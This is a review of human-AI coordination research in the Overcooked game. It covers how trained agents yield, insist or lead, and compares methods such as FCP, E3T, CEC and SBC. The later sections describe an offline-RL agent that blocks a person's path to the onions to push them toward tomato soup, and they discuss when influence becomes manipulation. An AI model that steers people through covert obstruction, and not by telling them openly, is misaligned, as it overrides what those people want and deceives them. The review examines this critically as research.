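The mixed habit avoids the worst outcome with people and takes only 0.4 steps more with the clone (2.73 instead of 2.33). But training with this clone won't produce it, because training favors the habit that takes fewer steps. The mixed habit also requires the agent to count how long it has been blocked, which the 2019 agents couldn't do because they had no memory.

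The threshold may explain the behaviour in Coordination Ring. An agent carrying an onion to a pot goes between opposite corners, so the two ways round are about equally long and $d$ is close to 0. The threshold is then close to 1, and the agent should go whichever way the partner isn't coming from. With a plate, one way is shorter, so $d$ is larger and the threshold is lower, and insisting on the shorter way can be the better choice. Carroll and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and nobody has tested it by changing the length of the detour.

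#### Why a clone may yield too readily

A clone can have the wrong $y$ even if it fits the recordings perfectly. Suppose half of all people yield with probability 0.5 per step and the other half with probability 0.1. An agent that always insists loses an average of 1 step with the first group and 9 with the second, or 5 overall, so it should take a 4-step detour instead.

The clone's $y$ depends on how long the recorded encounters lasted. If they all ended after one step because the other person backed out, both groups contribute equally and $y$ is the average, 0.3, which is above the threshold, so the agent learns to insist. If the other person always held out until the recorded player yielded, stubborn people would supply 10 blocked steps for every 2 from the others. The data would then contain 2 yields in 12 steps, giving a $y$ of 0.17, and the agent would learn to go round.

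Recordings of considerate pairs can produce a pushy agent. They rarely show how people react to a partner that won't move, and the agent then creates that situation.

Knott and colleagues' hand-built human model has a setting called "compliance", the probability that the simulated person takes avoiding action, such as stepping back, after bumping into the other player. Compliance is similar to $y$, and a designer can set it directly instead of relying on the recordings.

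### The rule for stuck clones

Carroll and colleagues made a clone act at random after it had been stuck for three timesteps. This rule keeps track of recent timesteps, which the clone can't do because it has no memory. As far as the researchers could tell, the rule didn't significantly change the clones' behaviour except in the intended way.

The rule could still change what the agent learns from the clones. Suppose a clone that would never yield on its own meets the agent where one step back by the clone would clear the way. After the clone has tried to move forward and failed three times, the rule makes it act at random, and one of its six possible actions is the step back. Each further step then has a 1 in 6 chance of ending the encounter, so the agent loses 8 steps on average, the first three plus about five more. If a detour would add more than 8 steps, the agent's best response is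 to stand firm and wait for the rule to move the clone.

An agent with memory could learn a worse lesson, that a partner who has held out for three steps is about to give in. At the start of the encounter, insisting delays the agent by 8 steps on average, so it would take a 6-step detour instead. But once it has been blocked for three steps, the average remaining delay is only 5 steps, so it would keep insisting. A person who has held out that long may be planning to stay.

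This is an inference from how the rule works. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor the later studies described here tested whether agents learn to wait clones out. Carroll and colleagues' simulated tests would be unlikely to show the problem, because the proxy was also a clone and followed the same rule. A simple test would pair the finished agent with a partner that never moves and count the steps before the agent gives way. Comparing the result with that of an agent trained without the rule would show how much the rule contributes.

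The rule is also used in models not made by cloning. Knott and colleagues' hand-built model plans its actions, but it also acts at random when it has been stuck for some time.

### Freezing in cloned models since 2019

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, wanted one clone that could play in any of about $10^{13}$ small kitchens. They couldn't rely on the hand-picked numbers from 2019, so they gave the clone the full state of the game. When they paired it with its own copy in five test kitchens, it never delivered a soup. It would start on the task and then freeze.

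The clone still did well on the usual measure, prediction error on new data. Its error was 1.60, about the same as that of clones that could play. The researchers found that it reached this score largely by assigning too much probability to waiting. A designer who chooses a clone by its prediction error could therefore choose one that freezes, and should also check whether the clone can finish the task.

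To fix this, they started from the network of a self-play agent and then trained it on the recordings. The clone can already make soup, so it only has to learn from the data how people differ from a near-perfect player. These clones did deliver soup. Agents trained with them scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by small margins, while agents trained with the frozen clone did worse than agents trained by plain self-play.

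Yang and colleagues also noticed that self-play agents often forced their partners to change course, whereas agents trained with the improved clones stayed out of the way. But a program simulated both the partners and the "people" in the recordings, waiting at random on half of its steps and otherwise following a plan. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the remedy for freezing than for any claim about how people yield. Starting from self-play could also bring back the original problem, because a clone trained on data with few collisions may keep the self-play agent's way of handling them.

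A cruder fix is to stop the clone from waiting at all. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* follows earlier work in removing the "stay" action from the clone's predictions while keeping the random-action rule. This gets the clone moving, but it also changes $y$. Suppose a blocked person stands still on 58% of time steps and steps back on 10%. Without "stay", the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the clone steps back on $0.10/0.42$, or 24%, of time steps. For a 4-step detour, this raises $y$ from below the threshold of 0.2 to above it, so the agent learns to insist when it should have learned to go round this person.

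Clones also miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found this by comparing the paths of clones and people in three of the 2019 layouts, including Coordination Ring. It warns that tests with clones can't give a complete comparison of training methods. An agent might handle every encounter with a clone and still fail with a person who takes a different route.

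*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) tries to make imitation adjustable by linking imitated behaviour to short verbal descriptions. For Coordination Ring, the closest description at each listed timestep is about changing movement to avoid congestion. If such descriptions reliably control the model's behaviour, a designer could ask for a training partner that gives way more or less often. A close match between behaviour and a description doesn't show that the description controls the behaviour, and a count of blocked steps would be better evidence.

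The recordings have changed less than the methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the 2019 games and clones that are networks with two layers of 64 units. It uses 70% of the games for training and the rest to build a held-out clone for evaluation. In Forced Coordination, that clone learned from three games.

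## Training with varied partners and varied environments

An agent that always practises with the same partner needs to learn only one habit. Suppose instead that half of its training partners walk clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen and the other half walk anticlockwise. An agent that commits to one direction collides with half of them. If a collision delays it by $c$ steps, it loses $c/2$ steps on average. Standing still first to see which way the partner goes loses one step, so it is better whenever $c > 2$.

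Varied partners also change what an agent should do in the one-cell passage. In the earlier example, half the people yield with probability 0.5 per step, the other half with probability 0.1, and the detour takes 4 steps. An agent that can remember how long it has been blocked doesn't have to always insist or always go round.

| Agent's habit | Steps lost, partner yields at 0.5 | Steps lost, partner yields at 0.1 | Average |
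|---|---|---|---|
| Detours at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Insists for 1 step, then detours | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Insists for 2 steps, then detours | 1.75 | 4.95 | 3.35 |
| Insists for 4 steps, then detours | 1.19 | 5.72 | 3.45 |
| Always insists | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The best habit is to try for two steps and then give up, which an agent can't learn by practicing with a single clone. Each blocked step makes it more likely that the partner is stubborn. That probability starts at 50% and rises to 76% after two blocked steps. By then the chance that the partner yields on the next step has dropped to 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2 at which a 4-step detour becomes better.

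To learn this habit, the agent needs memory and some partners who don't yield easily. If every partner in the pool yields readily, the agent will learn to insist, even if the partners differ widely in other ways.

### Partners from separate runs and earlier stages

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a simple way to build a varied pool of partners. They trained 32 agents in self-play, each starting from a different random network, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. For each agent, they kept the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final score, and the finished agent. The earlier versions stood in for less skilled partners.

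They then trained a new agent with memory as the best response to all 96 policies, picking a partner at random for each game. The partners were frozen, so only the new agent could adapt.

Including less skilled partners in training greatly improved the agent's results. When paired with a clone of human players, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. When paired with untrained partners, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Training with more partners also helped, up to a point. Average deliveries with the clone rose from 8.4 when the training partners came from 4 self-play runs to 10.6 with 32 runs, but only to 10.8 with 128.

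The new agent probably learns different things about giving way from the two kinds of partner. Finished self-play agents tend not to give way, so the new agent should learn to go around them. An untrained partner moves more or less at random, so the new agent may learn to wait for it to step aside by chance, as with the rule for stuck clones. The researchers did not test either effect.

In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. After every two games, they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soup overall than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play (32 agents that learn together) or with a model that imitates people (p < .001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to all three, though only just significantly so for the agent trained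 with the imitation model (p = .047).

The advantage of varied partners over human data might have been smaller with a better clone of human play. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per layout and used half of the data to build the training clone, while the 2019 study had about 16 games per layout.

"Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" measured how much of each game the players spent moving, rather than counting collisions, because players who move more are probably colliding less. The FCP agent moved the most in every layout except Forced Coordination, about 35% of the time overall. But an agent that paces back and forth in front of a person would also move a lot. One participant described the problem more directly, saying that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

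The FCP agent also used both cooking pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Using both pots should make the agent less likely to wait for a soup from one while the person is filling the other.

### A copy that sometimes acts at random

Building a pool takes time, since the partners have to be trained before the agent. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, avoid it with a method called E3T. The agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) writes the partner's policy as

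$$\pi_p = \epsilon\,\pi_r + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e$$

where $\pi_e$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi_r$ acts at random, and $\epsilon$ is the share of randomness. A second part of the network looks at the partner's recent actions and predicts the next one. The agent then chooses its own action based on both the kitchen and the prediction, so it could hold back if the partner seems about to enter the passage.

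The randomness gives the agent continued practice with partners who go the wrong way. It also makes every partner give way eventually. Suppose the copy would never back out by choice and only one of the six actions clears the way. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the copy takes that action by accident with probability 0.05 per step, and an agent that insists loses 19 steps on average. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the agent loses only 11. Adding more noise can therefore make insisting more attractive.

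In a related approach, the agent works out what type of partner it has. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, grouped recorded strategies into types and trained an agent to respond to each. During play, the agent keeps a weight for every type and lowers it when that type predicts the partner's actions badly. It also redistributes a little weight evenly across all types at every step, so that it never rules one out. When they swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution stayed committed to the first partner's type, and its score fell. A person who changes direction after several laps of the ring could cause the same problem.

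Li and colleagues tested their agent with 119 people and reported that it scored higher than two alternatives. People also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than a plain best response to a pool of partners. With AI partners in the Forced Coordination layout, however, the plain best response scored 69.7 and their agent scored 28.3, perhaps because adapting helps less when the layout fixes the roles. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the method, found that the method came first and E3T second, but compared them only on score.

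### The same partner in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept plain self-play and varied the kitchen instead. They first tried this method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), on a small puzzle called the Dual Destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid that has two green goal squares. Every step subtracts 1 point, and the agents earn 3 points per step while they stand on different goals. Both goals are equally far from both agents, so it doesn't matter which agent takes which goal, as long as they choose different ones.

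Self-play agents settle on one way of dividing the goals and often fail with partners from another training run. A Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agent can learn to take whichever goal its partner leaves free, but it failed when the researchers moved the goals and starting positions. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) agents trained with new positions in every game and never trained on the original arrangement. When CEC agents from separate runs were paired in that arrangement, they scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly responsive agent would get.

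This result is surprising because the agents only practised with copies of themselves. One likely reason is that a habit such as "take the top goal" stops working when the goals move, while "take the goal the other player isn't heading for" works everywhere. Separate training runs are then more likely to arrive at the same rule. The agents also needed memory, and those without it could not reach a positive score. The method is less reliable when there are more ways to succeed. Adding a second pair of goals raised the number of solutions from two to four, and the CEC score fell to 0.404, although FCP scored lower (0.251).

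Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It also ensures that the players can reach what they need. They held out the five original kitchens for testing, but this only meant that no training kitchen had all its items in the same places as an original. The agents had still trained in corridors with the same shape as those in the test.

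Changing kitchens may also keep collisions in the training data, whereas two copies in a single kitchen soon stop colliding. When the positions of the pots and onions keep changing, no single route works for long, so the copies should get more practice at deciding who goes first. This practice cannot make both copies deferential, because one yields and the other goes in every resolved encounter, so the policy's average yield rate in self-play is always 50%. Varied kitchens can, however, change when the agent yields and how it responds if the other player doesn't yield or go as expected.

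#### The study with 80 people

The researchers recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played several rounds of 200 timesteps with different agents in random order and answered seven questions after each round. The agents included CEC and a version of it fine-tuned for another 100 million steps in the test kitchen.

Both versions of CEC scored higher with people than self-play and FCP agents did, but lower than E3T. Yet people rated CEC the best at adapting to them, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable to work with. It also had the fewest collisions on average. Across all ratings, the researchers report a significant advantage over E3T only for the fine-tuned version (p < .01). They also noticed while playing that CEC was much better at getting out of the way.

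#### Does giving way explain the lower score?

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC scores lower because it adapts to people even when their plan is poor, while E3T may focus too much on the score. This could well happen in Counter Circuit when a person carries every onion the long way round instead of passing it over the counter. An agent that adapts to that plan will deliver less soup than one that pushes the person toward the better one.

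The collision counts and ratings suggest that CEC is more accommodating than E3T, but they aren't evidence that this is why it scores lower. If accommodation were the cause, CEC should fall furthest behind E3T when paired with the weakest players. The study doesn't report that comparison, and it didn't sort people's plans into good and bad ones.

There are several other possible causes:

- **Practice in the test kitchen.** E3T trained for 3 billion steps in the kitchen where people then met it. The fine-tuned CEC agent had also practised there and still scored below E3T, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But E3T had 30 times as much practice in that kitchen.
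- **Unfinished training.** CEC's scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of time and money.
- **E3T's extra parts.** E3T had a noisy partner and a predictor, and CEC had neither. The researchers tried combining the two methods, but the average score with separately trained partners in the original kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. The combined agent had learned much more slowly, so this doesn't show what either part would contribute to a fully trained CEC agent.

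Collision counts are also hard to compare between teams, because a team that does less work has fewer chances to collide. Suppose one team collides 12 times while delivering 6 soups and another collides 9 times while delivering 4. The second team has fewer collisions but more per soup (2.25 against 2). An agent could get a low count just by standing in a corner all game.

A better test would pair both agents with a scripted partner that follows an efficient plan. If CEC still scored lower than E3T, poor human plans couldn't fully explain its lower score.

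Training in varied kitchens doesn't completely remove conventions either. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that separately trained CEC agents still behave differently in the same situation in Counter Circuit. A new agent trained with a pool of these agents as partners scored higher than CEC did with unfamiliar AI partners. The paper's main measure in tests with people was again the average score.

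### Partners that avoid certain states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied partners without changing the kitchen. In their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), "blocking" has a different meaning from the one used so far. A player loses reward for entering a blocked state during training, but can still enter it, and nobody is standing in the way.

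A state is a snapshot of the whole game, including where both players are and what they are holding. If $\tilde{S}$ is the set of penalised states, the partner's reward for moving to state $s'$ is

$$\tilde{r} = r - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{S}} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is now a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the game gets closer to a penalised state. If that state shows a player carrying an onion along the top of the ring, the partner has a reason to carry onions along the bottom instead. Penalising a different state can produce a partner with a different route, and both partners still make soup.

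The partner policy receives the list of penalised states and trains with copies of itself. The agent that will meet people trains on the ordinary reward, with copies of itself in about half of its games and with these partners in the rest. It never sees the list, so it has to judge from the partner's behaviour which way the partner wants to go. Some of these partners are also likely to refuse to back out in particular places, because doing so would bring them closer to a penalised state. This would give the agent useful practice for meeting people whose reasons it can't see, but the study didn't measure how often the partners yield.

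Some states are bad for training. A partner that avoids picking up plates can't deliver soup, and an agent that trains with it may learn to do everything alone. The researchers therefore use value-guided sampling. They estimate how much each penalty lowers the total reward a player can expect from the start of the game. They then choose each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$, where $\Delta V$ is this loss, and raise $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training. Every state is equally likely at first, but by the end a state with a loss of 3 comes up about one-twelfth as often as one with a loss of 0.5. When states were chosen evenly throughout training instead, the score with separately trained partners in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119.

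Kang and colleagues also reran the earlier methods. Here are the scores in the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues used with people.

| Method | Counter Circuit, own copy | Counter Circuit, other runs | Coordination Ring, own copy | Coordination Ring, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| CEC | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
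| SBC | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

SBC uses E3T's predictor and random actions. Without the partners with penalised states, it is essentially E3T, and its average scores matched E3T's in all five kitchens. Adding those partners raised the average from 126 to 279. Removing the predictor lowered the score in Coordination Ring from 316 to 193, although results varied widely between runs. The predictor probably helps there because the agent has to work out which way its partner is about to go.

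The comparison somewhat favours SBC, because the researchers tuned its penalty separately for each kitchen and trained their FCP agents for 30 million steps, compared with a billion in the original study.

#### The study with 40 people

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. SBC scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, where a collision is an attempted move blocked by the other player. After each game, people rated fluency, meaning how well they and the AI had coordinated as a team, from 1 to 7. SBC was again rated highest.

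Dividing collisions by deliveries fixes the problem with the raw count, but it makes an agent look better when its games have more deliveries, even if people bump into it just as often. Across the five kitchens, games with SBC averaged 2.9 deliveries and games with plain self-play averaged 1.2. If both had 6 collisions per game, SBC would have about 2 per delivery and self-play 5. It would help to see collisions per game and per delivery for every agent.

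Neither figure shows who gave way, because an agent that always advances has few collisions if the person learns to step aside early. There is better evidence that SBC fits in with people when dividing the work. It received 2.2 items per game from the person, compared with 0.7 for E3T. It passed about as many items itself as FCP did (1.4 and 1.5 per game).

The results with people also differ from those with AI partners. When paired with separately trained agents of their own type, FCP agents outscored E3T agents in every kitchen. But with people, E3T averaged 2.6 deliveries and FCP 1.4. Similarly, Jha and colleagues found that CEC beat E3T with AI partners but lost to it with people. An agent that works with many other agents may therefore not work with a person.

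### What the methods do to yielding

The evidence that varied training makes agents more willing to give way is strongest for CEC, where the collision counts, the ratings and the researchers' own games all support it. Teamwork was smoother with SBC, but this could come from yielding or just from choosing better routes. FCP trains with partners that never adapt to it, so it should learn to give way to people with firm habits, but the study with people provides only indirect evidence that it does. E3T's predictor gives it the information it needs to yield, but its reward doesn't favour yielding when insisting is faster.

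| Method | What could change yielding | Measured with people, besides score |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | Frozen partners with different conventions and skill levels | Preference, time spent moving, use of pots |
| E3T | Random actions by the partner, prediction of its next move | Collisions and ratings, in the CEC and SBC studies |
| CEC | New kitchens in which fixed routes stop working | Total collisions, seven ratings |
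| SBC | Partners that avoid particular states | Collisions per delivery, fluency, items passed and received |

None of these studies reports a yield rate. Many of their comparisons, including every test with AI partners described here, measured only the score, which doesn't show who gave way.

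## Training an agent to lead, follow or influence

People can change their plans, unlike the frozen partners in Fictitious Co-Play. For example, if a person carries every onion the long way round a counter, an agent may get them to pass onions across it by repeatedly doing so itself. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses the term *co-adaptation* for cases where both partners change their behaviour or expectations while working together.

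This gives the agent a new reason to insist. Insisting could only save a few steps in the one-cell passage, but here it may lead the person to switch to a better plan for the rest of the task. Some people will refuse, though, and the agent doesn't know in advance which ones.

### A hidden value for willingness to switch

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot works better facing the door, because its forward-facing sensor can then see the way out. A person who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way, and the table doesn't move while the two disagree.

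Each way of carrying the table is a *mode*. The person's *adaptability*, $\alpha$, is the probability that they switch to the robot's mode after a disagreement. It resembles the yield probability $y$ in the passage example, but adapting means taking up the robot's plan rather than just stepping aside once.

The robot can't observe $\alpha$, so it keeps a probability for each possible value and updates it after every disagreement:

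$$P(\alpha \mid \text{switched}) \propto \alpha\,P(\alpha), \qquad P(\alpha \mid \text{refused}) \propto (1-\alpha)\,P(\alpha)$$

Each refusal shifts the estimate towards low values. The model also includes a small chance that the person does something unrelated to either plan, in which case the robot does not change its estimate.

The modelled person remembers only the last few steps and responds to the plan the robot followed most often during those steps. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) defends this assumption by arguing that people carrying a table have little time to choose their actions.

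The researchers specified the model of the person, and a planning program computed the robot's policy with the highest expected reward under that model, so the robot did not learn by trial and error. In simulated runs, the robot gave in after two steps to a person with $\alpha = 0$. A person with $\alpha = 1$ switched after one step, and one with $\alpha = 0.75$ switched after several steps.

Pure deference and pure assertiveness are the two ends of this model. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the model to a robot arm that a person helps to steer. The robot always helps with the person's goal if the designer fixes adaptability at 0 and penalizes both goals equally. Fixing adaptability at 1 makes the robot always head for the goal it rates best.

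### How many times to insist

Suppose an agent can ask a person to switch to its plan, without words, by following that plan for one step. The person is equally likely to be flexible, switching with probability 0.8 per request, or stubborn, switching with probability 0.1. Each request takes time, which lowers the score by 1 point, and a switch raises the score by 5 points over the rest of the task.

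If $\bar{\alpha}$ is the expected probability of a switch, another request is worth making when

$$5\bar{\alpha} - 1 > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar{\alpha} > 0.2$$

$\bar{\alpha}$ starts at 0.45, the average of 0.8 and 0.1, so the agent insists. A flexible person refuses with probability 0.2 and a stubborn one with probability 0.9, so one refusal lowers the chance that the person is flexible from 50% to 18%. $\bar{\alpha}$ falls to 0.23, still above the threshold, so the agent insists again. After a second refusal, $\bar{\alpha}$ falls to 0.13, below the threshold, and the agent follows the person's plan.

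The rule covers only the next step, but planning further ahead leads to the same decision here. Each refusal lowers $\bar{\alpha}$, so if a third request isn't worth making, a fourth won't be either.

| Agent's habit | Points gained, flexible person | Points gained, stubborn person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insists once, then follows | 3 | -0.5 | 1.25 |
| Insists up to twice, then follows | 3.6 | -0.95 | 1.33 |
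| Insists up to three times, then follows | 3.72 | -1.36 | 1.18 |
| Insists until the person switches | 3.75 | -5 | -0.63 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first request. An agent that never gives up gains only 0.15 points more with a flexible person than one that stops after two requests, and it loses about 4 points more with a stubborn person.

How long the agent should insist also depends on when the disagreement happens. Near the end of the task, there is less time to benefit from a better plan. If switching gains only 2 points, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent should follow from the start. A designer can also increase the penalty for each request if they think requests annoy people. With a penalty of 2 points per request and the original gain of 5, the threshold is 0.4 and the agent insists only once.

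### The table-carrying study

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested their robot online with 69 people, using videos of a simulated version of the task. They compared it with a robot that always insisted on the better plan and with one prepared by *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preferences.

As expected, people switched to the robot's plan significantly more often with the mutually adaptive robot than with the cross-trained one, which does what the person wants and so gives them little reason to switch. The ratings are more informative, as people rated the mutually adaptive robot's performance as no worse than the cross-trained robot's and trusted it more than the robot that always insisted. But participants did not have to hold a heavy table while they disagreed with the robot, which may have made its insistence easier to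 tolerate.

The researchers also expected stubborn people to trust a robot that gave in to them, and then to become more willing to switch. A study of repeated table-carrying with 43 people did not support this. So a designer shouldn't assume that people will follow an agent later because it gives way now.

Another study, with 58 people, added a hallway where the person and the robot had to pass each other. People who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt in the hallway. An agent that works with the same person on a new task could therefore start from its earlier estimate of their adaptability.

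*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises experiments on carrying, navigation and shared control. Teams did significantly better when the robot could guide people than when it only adapted to them, because many people switched to follow its guidance. Trust ratings were similar in both cases.

Some people may refuse to follow a robot only because they don't know what it can do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled how a person's expectations of the robot change over time. Their robot chooses between an action that reveals its abilities and the best action given what the person already knows. In an experiment with people, this approach worked significantly better than policies that assumed the person would adapt completely.

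### Learning influence from recorded games

A designer may not be able to write down how people respond to influence. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had an agent learn this from recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings without trying out actions itself.

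The agent learns by a form of Q-learning, with $Q(s,a)$ as its reward estimate for action $a$ in state $s$. It could easily overrate actions that nobody took, since the recordings never show them failing. The method, conservative Q-learning, therefore adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first term grows when any action has a high estimate, and the second offsets this for actions that people took. The setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the agent is.

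The recordings don't need to contain a successful attempt at influence. In one game, a player may change their mind and leave a plate on a counter. In another, a player may pick up a plate just because it is close by. The agent can combine the two events and learn that leaving a plate near a person may get them to serve the soup.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 ordinary games and 5 in which one player had the extra job of moving ingredients to counters, without the other player's knowledge. Each game lasted 1,200 timesteps. They then created new tasks by changing the rewards attached to the recordings. In Asymmetric Advantages, soup earned double if the agent's partner delivered it. In Forced Coordination, soup made only from tomatoes earned double.

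Ten people then played with the trained agents, for 30 games of 400 timesteps per layout and method. The offline agent scored higher than agents trained with behaviour cloning, behaviour cloning on only the 10 best games, or Fictitious Co-Play. The scores appear in bar charts without exact figures. In one game, the agent put a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients, and the person put down their onion to plate the soup. That sequence never appeared in the recordings.

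#### Blocking the way to the onions

The second experiment used Counter Circuit and an open version of Asymmetric Advantages, where players can get in each other's way. Tomato soup again earned double. In 20 new recordings per layout, one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they lacked some information.

This time the agent also inferred its partner's strategy. One network turned the last four states of the game into eight numbers representing that strategy, and a second network used them to predict the partner's next action. The eight numbers also became part of the agent's input.

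In one game, the agent stood between the person and the onions until the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work. This blocking earned the agent reward by changing what the person cooked, whereas much of the blocking in Overcooked is a by-product of fixed routes. A tester could distinguish the two kinds of blocking with a scripted partner that heads for the onions and then turns towards the tomatoes. An agent that is blocking to influence its partner should stop blocking when the partner turns.

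The same ten people played another 30 games. The agent with the inferred strategy scored higher than one that received the same history without the extra prediction task, and both did much better than agents that saw only the current state.

Hong and colleagues give two reasons to think that people changed their behaviour. First, teams earned much more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100. This is weak evidence, because every game starts with empty pots and people get better with practice. Second, all the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner that always picked up onions. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the best agent's advantage depended on having a partner it could influence. But the researchers didn't count how often blocking made a person switch recipes.

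### When influence becomes manipulation

An agent with this skill could also steer people towards things that are bad for them, and the training method has no safeguard against this. Hong and colleagues created new tasks by changing the rewards on old recordings, and someone else could do the same to reward whatever benefits the agent's owner. The researchers call influence double-edged and point to recommender systems that waste people's time by optimizing for the wrong objective.

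One reply is that influence is acceptable when both players want the same thing. A person who wants a high score and doesn't know about the tomato bonus would presumably be glad to make tomato soup, and the agent then acts somewhat like a coach.

A shared goal justifies influencing a person only if the reward captures what that person wants. A person might care about making onion soup, or about walking to the onions without an agent in the way. They might also prefer to be told about the bonus. That would take one line of text on the screen, whereas blocking slows both players and leaves the person to guess the reason. Sharing a goal therefore justifies the tomato soup more easily than the blocking.

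Hong and colleagues suggest giving agents a proper sense of their own uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a plan with a 70% chance of gaining 5 points and a 30% chance of losing 5, because it may have misunderstood what the person wants. The expected gain is then only 2 points, which raises the threshold to 0.5, so the agent follows the person without insisting. The mutually adaptive robot has another protection, since a person can stop its attempts by refusing a few times.

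### Finding out what a partner can do

An agent can also learn to lead by training with programs that can follow. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) build these training partners in two steps. They first train agents in self-play, each with one fixed convention, and group those that score similarly with the same partners. They then train adaptive agents that can each follow some, but not all, of the conventions.

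The final agent trains with both kinds. It doesn't know which conventions a new partner can follow, or which of those would earn the most reward. So it learns to probe by trying a better convention for a few steps and adopting the partner's if the partner doesn't follow.

The researchers tested this in three tasks. In the matching game, both players had to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In the meeting game, they had to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they built an object together by using tools in a suitable order. When the partner in the matching game always kept to the worst convention, the ConventionPlay agent probed for 3 to 6 steps, whereas most other agents followed the partner's convention within 1 to 3.

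Here are the normalised scores in the versions where some conventions paid more than others. "Best other" is the highest score among seven alternatives.

| Task and payoffs | Fixed partners, best other | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best other | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, some differ | 41.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Matching, all differ | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
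| Meeting, some differ | 66.0 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| Meeting, all differ | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, some differ | 81.3 | 74.3 | 53.8 | 75.1 |
| Task-Relay, all differ | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues report that probing fixed partners lowers the agent's score by 0–5%. Most rows in the results table fit that range, but in Task-Relay with some differing payoffs, the agent scored 7 points less than the best alternative. Probing lowers the score more when a failed attempt uses up more of the task.

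The large gains in Task-Relay came from the agent sometimes going first. Agents trained only to follow often got into a stalemate with adaptive partners, because each waited for the other to commit to a plan. When every convention gave the same reward, the ConventionPlay agent had no consistent advantage.

All the partners in these tests were programs. A person might find three to six steps of apparent disagreement confusing, or might mistake the probe for the agent's final decision.

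### Training in levels

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) also trains an agent with adaptive partners, and tests it with people. Its version of Overcooked has three salads, each made of two ingredients. Each player adds one ingredient, so both have to choose the same salad, and they have 40 timesteps to deliver it.

Training has three levels. The level-0 players are hand-coded, and each always makes the same salad. The level-1 agents train with them and learn to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent, which is meant to work with people, trains with frozen level-1 agents and learns to commit first because they wait.

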